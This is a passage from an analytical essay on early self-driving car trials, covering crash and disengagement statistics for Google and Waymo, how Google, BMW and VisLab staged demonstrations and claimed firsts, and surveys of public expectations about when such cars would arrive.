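Averaging over the whole project assumes that the crash rate stayed the same, but eight of the 11 crashes Schoettle and Sivak studied happened in 2015. From September 2014 to November 2015, Google's cars crashed 21.2 times per million miles, according to Dixit, Chand and Nair's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). The move from motorways to city streets probably explains much of the increase. California's reporting rule may explain some of it, since researchers had only Google's own list of earlier crashes.

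Small numbers also make it hard to compare Google's car models with each other. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, by Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), gives one crash per 40,322 miles for Google's small prototype and one per 54,153 for its Lexus. These rates are based on 10 and 12 crashes. If the two models had been equally safe, the prototype would have had about eight of the 22 crashes instead of 10, so the difference could easily be chance.

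Google preferred to talk about fault, and a spokesperson told Wieczner (2015) of Fortune, "Not once has our self-driving car been the cause of a collision". Yet a car can contribute to crashes for which another driver is legally responsible, for example by stopping where people don't expect it to. Teoh and Kidd found that other vehicles rear-ended Google's cars 7.1 times per million miles, compared with 2.7 times for the SHRP 2 volunteers' cars.

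Goodall used California's records up to March 2020 to examine crashes in which self-driving cars were hit from behind. Waymo's rate was 10.4 per million miles, and in 37 of its 47 cases the car had already stopped. Human drivers in the SHRP 2 study had a rate of 7.6 in business and industrial districts, the closest match to Waymo's usual streets, and the confidence intervals overlap. Busy streets may therefore account for much of the difference. Across all companies, though, stopped self-driving cars were hit unusually often, which suggests that when and where they stopped may have mattered more than how hard they braked.

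### The bus in Mountain View

Until 14 February 2016, Google could say that its cars had never caused a collision. That day, one of its Lexuses moved to the right side of a wide lane to turn right, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. The car waited for some traffic to pass, then began to move back towards the centre of the lane at less than 2 mph and hit the side of a public bus coming up from behind at about 15 mph.

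Nobody was hurt. The computer had detected the bus but predicted that it would slow down or stop. The safety driver had seen it too, but did not take over because they made the same prediction. Google accepted some responsibility because there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. It also changed its software to reflect that large vehicles are "less likely to yield to us than other types of vehicles", according to the World Economic Forum's *How safe are robot drivers?* (2016).

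The collision was minor, but it noticeably weakened the record as evidence of safety. By the end of January, Google's cars had driven 1,419,672 autonomous miles without causing a crash, which ruled out rates worse than one such crash per 470,000 miles. With one crash over roughly the same distance, the record could rule out only rates worse than one per 300,000 miles.

It also revealed a weakness in using people as a backup, because the safety driver and the software had made the same wrong assumption.

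### The crashes that safety drivers prevented

These rates describe a car and a safety driver working together. Robohub's *Automated vehicle crashes* (2015) pointed out that outsiders could not put the crashes in statistical context without knowing when test drivers intervened. Google's first disengagement report, published the following year, supplied part of this information.

The rate of 21.2 crashes per million miles corresponds to nine crashes in the 424,331 miles that the report covers. Google's simulator indicated that safety drivers had prevented another 13 contacts over the same distance. If all of those had happened, the total would have been 22, or about 52 per million miles. The SHRP 2 rate for crashes of every severity was 20.2 per million miles. Google's cars had crashes about as often as people did, but might have had more than twice as many if safety drivers hadn't been there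 to intervene.

This comparison is rough. Some simulated contacts may have been too slight to count as crashes in SHRP 2. The SHRP 2 volunteers also drove on easier roads. On the other hand, the 13 contacts leave out the failures that the cars detected themselves.

*Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* makes a smaller correction. It counts 14 crashes in 2.1 million miles between 2010 and 2016, all the other driver's fault, and adds seven that simulations predicted would have happened without a safety driver. Seven seems low, since Google's simulations showed 22 contacts in the 27 months to November 2016 alone, so the paper may have used a narrower definition. Even with only seven added, the self-driving car would have caused a third of the 21 crashes.

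### Driverless miles by 2026

The evidence is much stronger when nobody in the car can take over, because researchers don't have to work out what would have happened without the takeover. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year, and found that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That distance is about 200 times what Google's cars had covered when the first studies appeared.

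Waymo carried out that analysis itself. Its researchers had described their methods in earlier papers, including Kusano and colleagues' 2025 study of 56.7 million miles. One method is to add an estimate of unreported crashes to the police figures. Another is to compare only crashes that rarely go unreported, such as those that set off an airbag.

The main independent check is *Rise of the machines* (2026), an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger. Teoh and Kidd also wrote the 2017 paper. The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to the federal road safety agency, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. Removing incidents on private property, incidents in manual mode and events that were not really crashes left 736. The researchers then used the written descriptions to judge whether a reasonable person would have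 reported each crash to the police. That left 159 crashes, 64 of them involving driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The figures for human drivers came from the same urban areas but excluded motorways, which the driverless cars did not use at the time.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers | Difference |
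|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

Chance cannot explain the overall result, since the interval for the difference runs from 60 to 75 per cent. The injury figure is also almost the same as Waymo's. But the two analyses are not fully independent, because IIHS used Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports that the companies wrote.

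Waymo's advantage varied by city. Its overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, although Waymo had only two crashes there. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether they did better or worse than human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, although they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. The San Francisco figures for human drivers covered the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This partly explains the low injury rate, but not the 68 per cent reduction in crashes overall.

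The human average is also a modest standard. Goodall (2021) notes that it includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that only matches it performs somewhere between a drunk driver and a sober one. Waymo's crash rates are well below the average, but the IIHS study did not compare Waymo's cars with attentive, sober drivers.

Deaths remain the hardest outcome to measure. None of the driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study was fatal, but human drivers in the same areas would be expected to have only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles. A fleet no safer than they are would have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. The 270 million miles in Waymo's own analysis come close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths and the car's safety stays the same throughout. Waymo's software and service areas changed during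 those years.

Nobody can make the same calculation for Waymo's competitors. Companies must report crashes to the federal agency but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo published enough mileage data for a comparison, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

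## How the trials were shown to the public

Between 2009 and 2016, most of the public learned about self-driving cars from blog posts, films, talks and journalists' accounts of a ride, rather than from crash studies or disengagement reports. The teams chose what to put in these presentations, and comparing them with the technical papers shows what the teams left out.

### Why companies give demonstrations

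The sociologist Claude Rosental studies "demos", in which someone shows a technology working in front of an audience. In a chapter of *Tech | Demo* (edited by Eckel, Ernst and Schröter, 2023), Rosental describes one given at a conference in Jerusalem in 2020. A start-up had turned a Wi-Fi box into a radar that could detect when an elderly person fell at home. The founder introduced "John", an 80-year-old played by a visibly young actor, who sat down on a sofa, got up and fell over. A screen then showed an alert to John's son and a call for an ambulance. The demo took just over three minutes.

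The audience saw the box detect one planned fall, but could not tell how often it would miss a real one or call an ambulance when nobody had fallen. Rosental argues that demos bring people together as well as serving as proofs. Investors use them to decide which companies to back, journalists get attractive pictures, and politicians can associate themselves with progress. Presenters therefore pick very few features and build a simple story around them. In *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l'aide de démos*, Rosental (2019) had already compared demos to a mixture of theatre, advertising and film trailer, and stressed how much they cost to stage.

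A ride in a self-driving car is well suited to showing only the successes, because the passenger sees the wheel turn by itself but cannot see the earlier attempts that failed.

### Google's announcement in October 2010

On Wednesday 6 October 2010 Google took John Markoff of the New York Times on a half-hour ride along Highway 101 and through Mountain View. Three days later Thrun announced the project on the company's blog in *What we're driving at* (Google, 2010). Markoff's report, *Google Cars Drive Themselves, in Traffic* (The New York Times, 2010), came out the same weekend. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, had already told a technology conference in late September that "your car should drive itself". Weintraub (2010), in *Would you let Google drive you to work?*, recalled that the remark had seemed off-topic.

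In his post, Thrun named roads that many Americans know from films, including Lombard Street, Hollywood Boulevard and the Golden Gate Bridge. He gave a total of more than 140,000 miles and called this "a first in robotics research". The claim is accurate for distance, since no team had driven even 10,000 miles autonomously before 2009, according to a later Google statement quoted by GPS World.

Thrun also disclosed that the cars were "never unmanned", with a trained safety driver behind the wheel and a second person monitoring the software. He added that somebody had driven each route beforehand to map it, and that the project was "very much in the experimental stage". But the post did not mention how often the safety drivers had taken over. Readers learned only from Markoff that the 140,000 miles had involved "occasional human control".

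Markoff's ride gives some idea of what "occasional" meant. Urmson took over twice in half an hour, once for the cyclist who ran a red light and once when a car ahead stopped and began to reverse into a parking space. If the car averaged 30 mph, it covered about 15 miles, with a takeover every 7 or 8 miles. Two takeovers are too few to give a reliable rate and are consistent with anything from one every 2 miles to one every 60. Urmson may also have been especially careful with a reporter on board, and Markoff thought the car would probably have avoided an accident by itself. Still, the newspaper's readers could consider the large totals alongside two specific takeovers, which the blog did not describe.

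The car also used sound for effect during the ride. A pleasant female voice announced crossings and turns, and when Urmson switched back to autonomous mode, the car made a whirring sound meant to recall a *Star Trek* spaceship going into warp drive.

### How the figures changed as they spread

Markoff wrote that seven cars had driven "1,000 miles without human intervention". This could mean a single trip, the sum of several trips or 1,000 miles for each car, and other writers interpreted it differently. *Google Tests Self-Driving Cars on Calif. Roads*, a news story, gave it as a total. Templeton wrote of "stretches of up to 1,000 miles" in *Google robocar breakthrough* but of one "remarkable 1,000 mile stretch" in *Google Robocars*. Physics Today's *Google developing robotic cars* (2010) repeated only the more flattering figure of 1,000 miles and left out the 140,000 miles driven with human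 help.

The 1,000 miles were most likely the total of the ten 100-mile routes that Waymo later described. A single 1,000-mile trip would suggest a much more reliable car. If a car needs a takeover every 100 miles on average, at random points, it will finish a 100-mile route without one about 37 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-mile trip only about once in 22,000 attempts.

Some accounts also left out the safety drivers. Tobe's (2010) headline, *Google' self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads*, wrongly described the miles as driverless. Olney (2014), summarising Markoff's ride for a radio station, wrote that it was no big deal "except that nobody was driving" and did not mention the two takeovers. The technology site VentureBeat mentioned the trained operators but concluded that the announcement proved "self-driving technology is already here".

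These writers could have avoided the mistake, since Google had said in its post who was in the car. The Los Angeles Times' *Google is testing self-driving cars* (2010) relied on the same post and reported that people on board could take over if there was a problem. Google is more responsible than the writers for the vagueness about how often they took over, because it had recorded the drives and could have given a number.

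Google caused a similar confusion in 2015, when it announced 1.7 million miles in May and then said in June that it had passed one million. VentureBeat's *Google's self-driving cars have driven over 1 million miles* explains that the May figure included manual driving. People had therefore driven roughly 700,000 of the 1.7 million miles, about 40 per cent.

### Thrun's talk and the car with a face

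In early 2011 Thrun spoke at TED, whose short talks reach a large audience online. Olivarez-Giles (2011) quotes much of the talk in the Los Angeles Times article *Google's Driverless Car project is personal for engineer Sebastian Thrun*. Thrun's best friend had died in a car accident when Thrun was 18, and he had decided to dedicate his life to saving a million people every year. He admitted he had not succeeded and called the talk "just a progress report".

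Thrun's ambition had grown since the October blog post, in which he suggested that the technology might halve the 1.2 million annual road deaths, saving about 600,000 people. Saving a million would mean preventing more than 80 per cent of those deaths.

Thrun also argued that nearly all fatal accidents among young people come from human error, "not machine error", and that machines could therefore prevent them. This does not follow, because human error was bound to cause most crashes when almost every car had a human driver. Replacing the drivers removes their errors but adds the computer's, so the net effect depends on how often the computer fails. That rate could not be worked out from the 140,000 miles Thrun cited, because safety drivers had corrected the computer an unknown number of times.

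Urmson's usual pitch included a smaller exaggeration about commuting. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, he said that Americans commute for 52 minutes a day, or 4 per cent of their lives. Thrun's post gives 52 minutes as the average per working day. Spread over a seven-day week, that comes to about 37 minutes a day, or 2.6 per cent.

The engineers' language also became more confident. The summary of Thrun and Urmson's talk for a September 2011 conference, reproduced in UMBC's *The Evolution of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describes the technology as "within reach of commercial realizations", though it had been very much experimental less than a year earlier.

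Google's later publicity relied more on pictures, such as the 2012 film of Steve Mahan in the driver's seat at a fast-food drive-through. The prototype it showed in 2014 was small and rounded, with headlamps like eyes and a black sensor where a nose would be. It looked like a cartoon animal, which made it seem harmless. Its soft front and low speed did make it less dangerous than an ordinary car, but people couldn't judge from its appearance how well the software drove. The prototype was shown without a steering wheel, which was equally memorable, but it had one on public roads.

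### BMW's relaxed drivers

BMW invited journalists to ride in its automated 5 Series in August 2011. For Car Enthusiast's *Feature drive*, reporter Jack Carfrae sat in the driver's seat on a motorway near Munich and pressed the steering wheel button that normally controlled the volume. The wheel immediately began to make tiny corrections. Carfrae found the first few minutes eerie and watched the mirrors and the road more closely than usual. Then, he wrote, "your confidence grows, and you settle down to let the car do its thing".

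BMW had told Carfrae that the driver had to remain in control all the time. He still began to relax within a single ride, though he carefully checked the blind spot whenever the car changed lanes. A year or so later, Google's employees went further and stopped watching the road on their commutes. People can start trusting the car during a press ride, but the ride is far too short for them to encounter the situations in which it fails.

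BMW was frank with Carfrae about those situations. It had wanted to drive the journalists from Munich to Stuttgart, but roadworks on the route prevented this. The car was also unsuitable for towns and minor roads, and BMW did not intend to produce it.

In January 2012 BMW released a film of the car on the motorway with the driver's hands off the wheel. *BMW shows hands-free driving on Autobahn* (Owano, 2012) reports that the narration made clear that the driver was responsible and must be able to take over at all times. Kämpchen added that the system worked on any motorway that BMW had already mapped to the centimetre. This requirement was demanding because BMW had to make the maps itself.

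Kämpchen also said the main challenge had been to develop algorithms for "entirely new situations". The technical papers do not support a broad reading of this phrase, since the software could only choose from a fixed set of states.

The films and rides also promoted a feature BMW did plan to sell. Carfrae expected a traffic-jam assistant, possibly on the next 7 Series, and Owano mentions a similar feature for the company's electric cars. It would steer, brake and accelerate at up to 25 mph, as long as the driver kept a hand on the wheel. The film went further than this planned feature, showing a driver with both hands off the wheel at motorway speed.

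### VisLab's public appearances

VisLab planned its journey to China as a public event as well as a test, and it did less autonomous driving to reach Shanghai on the planned date.

Journalists made the same mistake about the journey as about Google. Tobe wrote that a "driverless electric van" had completed the 8,000-mile trip, but the vans drove only about 5,100 of those miles autonomously. The VisLab team was partly to blame, because it titled its 2013 magazine article on the journey "A 13,000 km intercontinental trip with driverless vehicles".

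In November 2013 the researchers took BRAiVE to Kolding, Denmark, for a conference on geographic information. It drove through the town from the castle to the conference venue with Nikolaj Sonne, a well-known television presenter, on board. The University of Parma's press release, *BRAiVE senza conducente sulle strade della Danimarca* (2013), mentions filming by helicopters and drones, more than 700 people in the hall and a live broadcast. A caption describes BRAiVE as arriving "without a driver", but the release does not explain who was responsible for stopping the car. It also omits the length of the route, the car's speed and the number of takeovers, so an engineer could learn very little from it.

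The Parma drive in July 2013 left a far better technical record, but public accounts still differed from it. One magazine gave the length of the 13 km route as about 30 km. VisLab wrote on its website that the car had driven "in total safety", but reaching its destination without an accident on such a short trip does not establish that.

### Who was first?

Claims to be first attract reporters, and adding conditions makes them easier to make. VisLab claimed that its Parma drive was the first to combine a mixed route, public traffic and an empty driver's seat. Earlier drives in Germany and Spain had met several of these conditions.

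On 8 October 2010, the day before Google's announcement, the Technical University of Braunschweig presented Leonie as a world first. TU Braunschweig's *First automatic driving in real city traffic world wide* describes the project as the only one in the world to achieve automatic driving in real city traffic. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), a project partner, made the same claim in the headline of *World first* (2010). But Markoff had ridden through Mountain View's city traffic two days earlier, and BRAiVE had driven among cars and pedestrians in Rome in 2009. In their technical paper, Nothdurft and colleagues called Leonie "one of the first worldwide" but kept "First Fully Autonomous" in the title, although a co-driver had to enter the state of each traffic light by hand.

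The Spanish research group AUTOPIA put on its demonstration around Madrid in June 2012. Godoy, Pérez and colleagues (2015), in *A Driverless Vehicle Demonstration on Motorways and in Urban Environments*, describe two Citroën C3s travelling from San Lorenzo de El Escorial to Arganda del Rey. A person drove the first car, which radioed its position and speed to the second. The second car's computer turned these positions into a path and followed it, choosing its distance from the leader by the formula

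d = 10 + 0.6·v,

where d is in metres and v is the leader's speed in metres per second. At 80 km/h, the gap is about 23 metres.

The second car kept its gap to the leader within about a metre of the target, and in town its path stayed within 25 cm of the leader's. But it measured the gap by comparing the two cars' satellite positions, so a third vehicle cutting in between them would not have changed the measurement. Traffic police escorted both cars all the way, because Spanish rules did not allow autonomous vehicles on the road and the authorities treated the pair as a special transport.

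One photograph shows the person in the second car's driver's seat reading a book on the motorway. The image is more extreme than BMW's because this driver was not even watching the road. However, the team had to switch the autonomous system off in a 900-metre tunnel where satellite reception failed, so somebody had to know the tunnel was coming and be ready to drive. Godoy and colleagues report this openly but still conclude that the system drove more than 100 km autonomously. The sections of the route they list add up to 97.8 km, including the tunnel.

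The Madrid drive took place before the Parma test, on a mixed public route about seven times as long, but its task was much easier. In Parma, BRAiVE had no car to follow and recognised traffic lights itself. MadeInGermany had already recognised traffic lights in Berlin before the Parma test. According to The Engineer's *Computers and sensors aid car in autonomous Berlin drive*, it used two colour cameras to get through 46 sets of lights.

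VisLab acknowledged on its website that others had built similar systems, but wrote that the difference was the empty driver's seat. Its claim to be first therefore depends on that detail, which the team's own journal paper contradicts.

| Date | Place | Claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2010 | Braunschweig | First automatic vehicle in everyday city traffic (TU Braunschweig) | BRAiVE and Google's cars had already driven in cities |
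| 9 October 2010 | California | "A first in robotics research" (Google) | True of the distance, but the number of takeovers is unknown |
| 12 July 2013 | Parma | First drive on a mixed public route with the driver's seat empty (VisLab) | The journal paper puts an operator in the seat |
| Autumn 2015 | Austin | First fully self-driving trip on public roads (X) | A single trip of unknown length |

The last claim comes from X, the Google research division that had run the project. X describes Mahan travelling from a park to a doctor's office. Of the four, this is the strongest claim about unsupervised driving, because nobody else was in the car. The technical differences between these drives are more useful for judging progress than their order.

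### The people who shared the road

Other road users were part of these trials without agreeing to it. Google had briefed the local police, but its cars drove most of their first 140,000 miles before the public knew what they were. Urmson told Markoff that people noticed the cars but seemed to take them for a new version of Google's Street View cars.

*Co-existence or displacement* (Marres, 2020) examines how street trials affect the people around them. Noortje Marres, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, visited trials in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry between 2016 and 2018. The organisers had promised to find out how self-driving vehicles would interact with other road users, but she found fences, marshals and camera surveillance. The press could not report some tests until they were over. When Marres came across a self-driving pod in Milton Keynes, a marshal asked her to get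 out of the way because important guests were inside.

Marres argues that such a trial tests the technology but not its place in society, because the organisers adapt the street to the vehicle. She does not think this is inevitable and wants researchers to redesign the trials. Her argument applies well to the Madrid trial, where a police escort removed much of the uncertainty of sharing a motorway, but less well to Google's and BMW's everyday testing, where the cars mixed with ordinary traffic. The weakness of that testing was that the teams published little about how other people reacted to their cars.

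The terms "self-driving" and "autonomous" can also hide the people involved. Stilgoe, who studies science and technology at University College London, considers them misleading because assumptions about social needs and economic opportunities shape these cars, as they do other technologies. He sees the language as a problem for those who govern the technology. In the early trials, for example, staff mapped routes and a co-driver typed in the traffic lights, but a regulator who hears that a car drives itself may not think to ask about them.

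*Rejecting acceptance*, a paper on public dialogue about self-driving cars, criticises the idea that people who learn about the technology will accept it and then adopt it. This idea treats people as future customers instead of citizens with a say in what happens on their streets. On its website, VisLab comes close to this model. It says "everyone" recognises automation as a solution to road deaths, and looks forward to a world with no accidents, traffic jams, traffic lights or driving licences. VisLab admitted, however, that it did not know when any of this would happen.

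### The case for the demonstrations

A reader commenting on Templeton's 2010 article called Google's project a "rigged demo" because humans supervised the cars. Templeton disagreed, since Google had been very open about the safety drivers and had let a journalist report two takeovers. Templeton was not neutral, as he already knew members of the team and began consulting for it in January 2011, more than two years before he criticised VisLab's choice of sensors. But he was right about the disclosure, because a demo is rigged if the audience cannot find out how it works, and Google's post had explained the supervision.

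The other teams were often just as open. TU Braunschweig disclosed the co-driver's job in the same press release that announced a world first. VisLab's page on the Parma drive lists situations that BRAiVE could not handle well. BMW explained to reporters why they were not going to Stuttgart. In April 2014 Google wrote that it still had "lots of problems to solve", including driving on more of the streets in its home town. Anyone who read these statements in full would have had a reasonable idea of what the cars could do.

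Demonstrations also helped the teams get what they needed to continue. The Pribot's trip had helped win over Google's founders, and the drives in Nevada earned the company its licence there. VisLab used its page about Parma to thank the authorities and funders, offer its camera system to other laboratories for testing, and invite interest from young researchers, who were already applying from all over the world. The page does not show how much the drive brought in, because VisLab's main grant dated from 2008. But Rosental's argument that a drive can be worth staging even if it proves little about safety applies here.

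John Leonard, the MIT robotics professor, had "amazing respect for Google" but worried that the public would misunderstand its achievement, according to MIT News. The teams partly addressed this concern by usually describing the kinds of situation their cars could not handle, but they rarely said how often a person had to take over or how many attempts had failed before the one they showed. An audience needs those numbers to tell a typical drive from an unusually good one. Google could have added its takeover count to the 2010 post in a single sentence.

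## What people came to expect and what happened

People who wanted to know how soon these cars would be in ordinary use had to rely largely on dates from engineers, executives and journalists. Some dates were for a first ride and others for a car anyone could buy, and reports were often unclear about which was meant. By December 2026, people could hail a driverless car in more than a dozen American areas, but nobody could buy a car that drives itself everywhere.

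### Dates from Google

In October 2010 Markoff wrote in the New York Times that even the most optimistic predictions put deployment more than eight years away, but he didn't say whose predictions they were. That weekend Weintraub wrote that "most experts" believed the cars were at least eight years off. Three weeks later Tobe attributed the figure to Thrun. Neither Weintraub nor Tobe explained the change, so Markoff was most likely giving his own summary of what people in the field thought. Templeton was vaguer, writing in a comment under *Google robocar breakthrough* that the commercial opportunities were "still years away".

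Sergey Brin was more specific on 25 September 2012, when California's governor, Jerry Brown, rode to Google's headquarters in a self-driving Prius to sign the state's law on testing. According to the Mountain View Voice (2012), Brin said people could "count on one hand the number of years" before they could experience the technology. He said a broad group of employees would try the cars within a year, and the general public would get them "several years after that". Chea (2012) wrote in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, an AP report on the same event, that Brin expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade. The two timelines are compatible if Brin meant that people would ride in the cars years before they could buy them, but someone who read only one report would have had a very different idea of the wait from someone who read only the other.

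Brin also gave reasons for caution. The fleet had managed only about 50,000 miles without what he called a "safety critical intervention", and he said that was "not good enough". Even 50,000 consecutive miles without an intervention would rule out only rates worse than about one per 17,000 miles. The software also made the driver take control in construction zones, and Brin "pretty quickly got sick of that".

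In 2015 Chris Urmson tied the project's deadline to his elder son's driving test. BBC's *TED 2015* (2015) reports that the son was 11 and due to take the test in four and a half years, and that Urmson's team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". That put the deadline at about September 2019. In July Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) repeated the aim and again gave four and a half years, which moved the deadline to early 2020.

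The BBC described this as making the technology "standard on roads within five years", which goes further than what Urmson said, because a teenager could manage without a licence if driverless taxis served only one town. Urmson was also stating a goal rather than a forecast, though the two are easy to confuse when the speaker runs the project. Most car executives predicted a wait of a decade or more, according to Fortune (2015).

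Urmson changed the message in March 2016, in a talk at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016) quotes Urmson as saying that, according to the papers, the wait was "maybe three years, maybe it's thirty years". Both could be true because the wait depended on the place. IEEE Spectrum's *Google Self-Driving Car Will Be Ready Soon for Some* (2016) reports that the first commercial versions might work only in certain areas and kinds of weather, probably starting with sunny places and wide-open roads. Urmson had never said this publicly about the product, although the engineers had been explaining for years that their cars struggled with rain and snow.

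### Dates from BMW and VisLab

BMW's target dates were modest at first. In the 2013 announcement with Continental, El-Sherif wrote that the partners wanted highly automated functions "ready for implementation until 2020 and thereafter". This loosely worded goal covered only motorways and required the functions to be ready, not necessarily on sale.

By July 2016 the company was promising much more. With Intel and Mobileye, BMW Group (2016) announced that it would bring "highly and fully automated driving into series production by 2021". The release described level 3 as "eyes off", level 4 as "mind off" and level 5 as "driver off". It also described an opportunity for self-driving fleets in cities by 2021. A legal notice at the end warned that such statements were predictions and that events could differ materially.

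BMW had published nothing about its prototypes that supported a date for self-driving cars in cities. Its 2011 5 Series prototype was unsuitable for towns and could not drive through roadworks. Two years after the 2016 announcement, BMW presented the iNext, which was meant to be the basis for its driverless fleets, as a highly automated car with a steering wheel.

On its page about the Parma drive, VisLab wrote that it hoped people would take shared, driverless vehicles for granted "in a few decades", but it did not name a year.

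### The sceptics

In June 2016, Steven Shladover, an engineer who had helped found a California research programme on automated vehicles, set out the doubts in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*. He estimated from American statistics that human drivers had a fatal crash about once every 3.3 million hours and an injury crash about once every 64,000 hours. He argued that software that froze as often as a laptop could not come close to matching that record, and that engineers had no practical way to prove such complex code was safe.

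Shladover concluded that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until about 2075. But he thought systems restricted to particular places were likely within ten years, because engineers could leave out the hardest situations. He expected early uses in parking garages, campus shuttles and separate truck lanes, and thought the most widespread version would be private cars that drove themselves on certain stretches of motorway in good weather. Level 3 systems, he said, might never be used outside traffic jams, because it is so hard to regain the attention of a driver who has stopped watching.

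Other specialists disagreed widely. Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues, in *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?*, cite a 2014 survey of 217 people at a conference on automated vehicles. The median estimate for when the first fully automated cars would reach the American market was 2030. In another survey that year, of 3,500 transport professionals in London, 10 per cent thought level 4 vehicles would be common on British roads by 2030, and 30 per cent thought they never would be.

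### What the public believed

In March 2012 the market research firm J.D. Power surveyed more than 17,400 American vehicle owners. This was the earliest large survey from the period, and it measured whether people wanted the technology, not when they expected it. According to Gardner Web, 37 per cent were interested in a system that would steer, brake and accelerate without them, but only one in five were still interested after hearing that it would probably cost about $3,000. Many owners wanted to see the technology proved before they gave up control, according to BGR.

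For *A Survey of Public Opinion about Autonomous and Self-Driving Vehicles* (2014), Schoettle and Sivak collected usable answers from 1,533 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. Most had already heard of self-driving vehicles and had a positive first impression. Two-thirds of the Americans were interested in having the technology on their own car, Automotive Fleet reported. Yet about 54 per cent of all respondents were very concerned about riding in a vehicle with no driver controls, the kind Google had announced two months before the survey appeared. Most people in all three countries also thought humans were still the better drivers, according to *Despite expected benefits, concerns about self-driving vehicles still exist* (Degroat, 2014).

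People could therefore like the idea, want to own such a car and still doubt that it was safe. None of these answers includes a date.

In 15 online surveys between June 2014 and January 2019, Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked people to name the year when most cars in their own country would be able to drive "fully automatically". They got usable answers from 18,970 people in 128 countries, and the median was 2030. In the surveys from 2014 to 2016, between 15 and 22 per cent of respondents expected this by 2020, compared with 3 to 5 per cent in 2018.

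Part of that fall was inevitable, because in 2014 the year 2020 was far enough away to seem possible, while in 2018 people could see that most cars still had drivers. Among people who took part more than once, 39.4 per cent gave a later year when asked again and 35.3 per cent gave an earlier one, so individual views shifted only slightly towards caution.

The surveys have other weaknesses. The respondents were users of a crowdsourcing website, not a representative sample of each country. Most of the surveys did not define "fully automatically", so some people may have pictured a car that drives itself on motorways. Respondents also favoured years ending in zero, so 2020 and 2030 may not have been careful estimates. A separate group from a technical university gave a median answer of 2040.

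Even with these reservations, many people were clearly too optimistic. Those who said 2020 were wrong, and 2030 now looks almost impossible for "most cars", because with about three years left, carmakers have not started selling private cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

American attitudes had already become less favourable by 2017. In January and February that year, J.D. Power surveyed more than 8,500 people who had bought or leased a new vehicle in the previous five years, according to the firm's press release. Automotive Fleet's *Americans Still Distrustful of Autonomous Car Tech* (2017) reports that every age group except people between 23 and 40 had become more sceptical.

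### Whether the demonstrations caused the optimism

The surveys above are not good evidence that the films and press rides shaped people's expectations. Researchers did not show a film of a ride to some people, chosen at random, and then ask everyone when self-driving cars would arrive. Nor did they use the next best method, which was to ask similar people that question shortly before and after a major demonstration. J.D. Power's 2012 survey, for example, came 17 months after Google's announcement.

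The closest thing to direct evidence comes from four surveys in which Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked whether people had heard of Google's driverless car. Those who had heard of it predicted significantly earlier years. But people who follow technology are more likely to have heard of the car and may already have been optimistic. Respondents in richer countries, who probably see more technology news, also predicted earlier years.

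The researchers found the same pattern among people who had heard of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system on sale to the public, so the link is not specific to Google's demonstrations. Tesla's marketing could have had the same effect, or people who had heard of either system may have been more interested in cars and computers.

The surveys give little evidence that each demonstration raised hopes. J.D. Power found that interest in full automation at the stated price rose only from 20 per cent in 2012 to 21 per cent in 2013, although by then Google's cars had driven well over 300,000 miles and the company had made its film of Steve Mahan. Waymo's test mileage grew to 10 million by 2018, just as the share of people expecting self-driving cars by 2020 fell sharply.

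Carmakers' promises are a strong rival explanation. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, Nissan gave 2020 as its date for fully automated vehicles in August 2013, and BMW and Ford both gave 2021 in the summer of 2016. A survey respondent who answered "2020" could have been repeating Nissan's date without having seen a self-driving car. Companies that had invested heavily also had a reason to sound confident, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues warn that such conflicts of interest make the companies' predictions less reliable.

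Shladover blamed a feedback loop in which journalists used "autonomous", "driverless" and "self-driving" for very different systems, marketers wrote material that readers could interpret in many ways, and reporters preferred the most optimistic forecasts because they were more exciting. Some coverage of the early trials fits this account, such as the headline that described Google's supervised miles as driverless. But Shladover argued from experience and did not count or compare articles, so the essay cannot show how common the problem was or how much it changed readers' minds.

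People also had such expectations long before the trials. A book published in 1940 laid out a plan for automated highways in the United States. In the late 1980s the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that a "cybernetic chauffeur" would be driving people's cars by about 2000. In 2012 he admitted the forecast was wrong, but cited Google's project to argue that it was "not all wrong".

The demonstrations may have influenced expectations indirectly. A ride that impressed a politician or a rival company could plausibly have led to new laws and investment, and then to promises that reached far more people than the ride had. Schoettle and Sivak (2014) credit recent advances by Google, Daimler and Nissan with bringing self-driving vehicles to the forefront of public interest, but they offer this as background and did not test it. The surveys show only an association between knowing about these cars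 and expecting them soon.

### Waymo's service and the freeway ban

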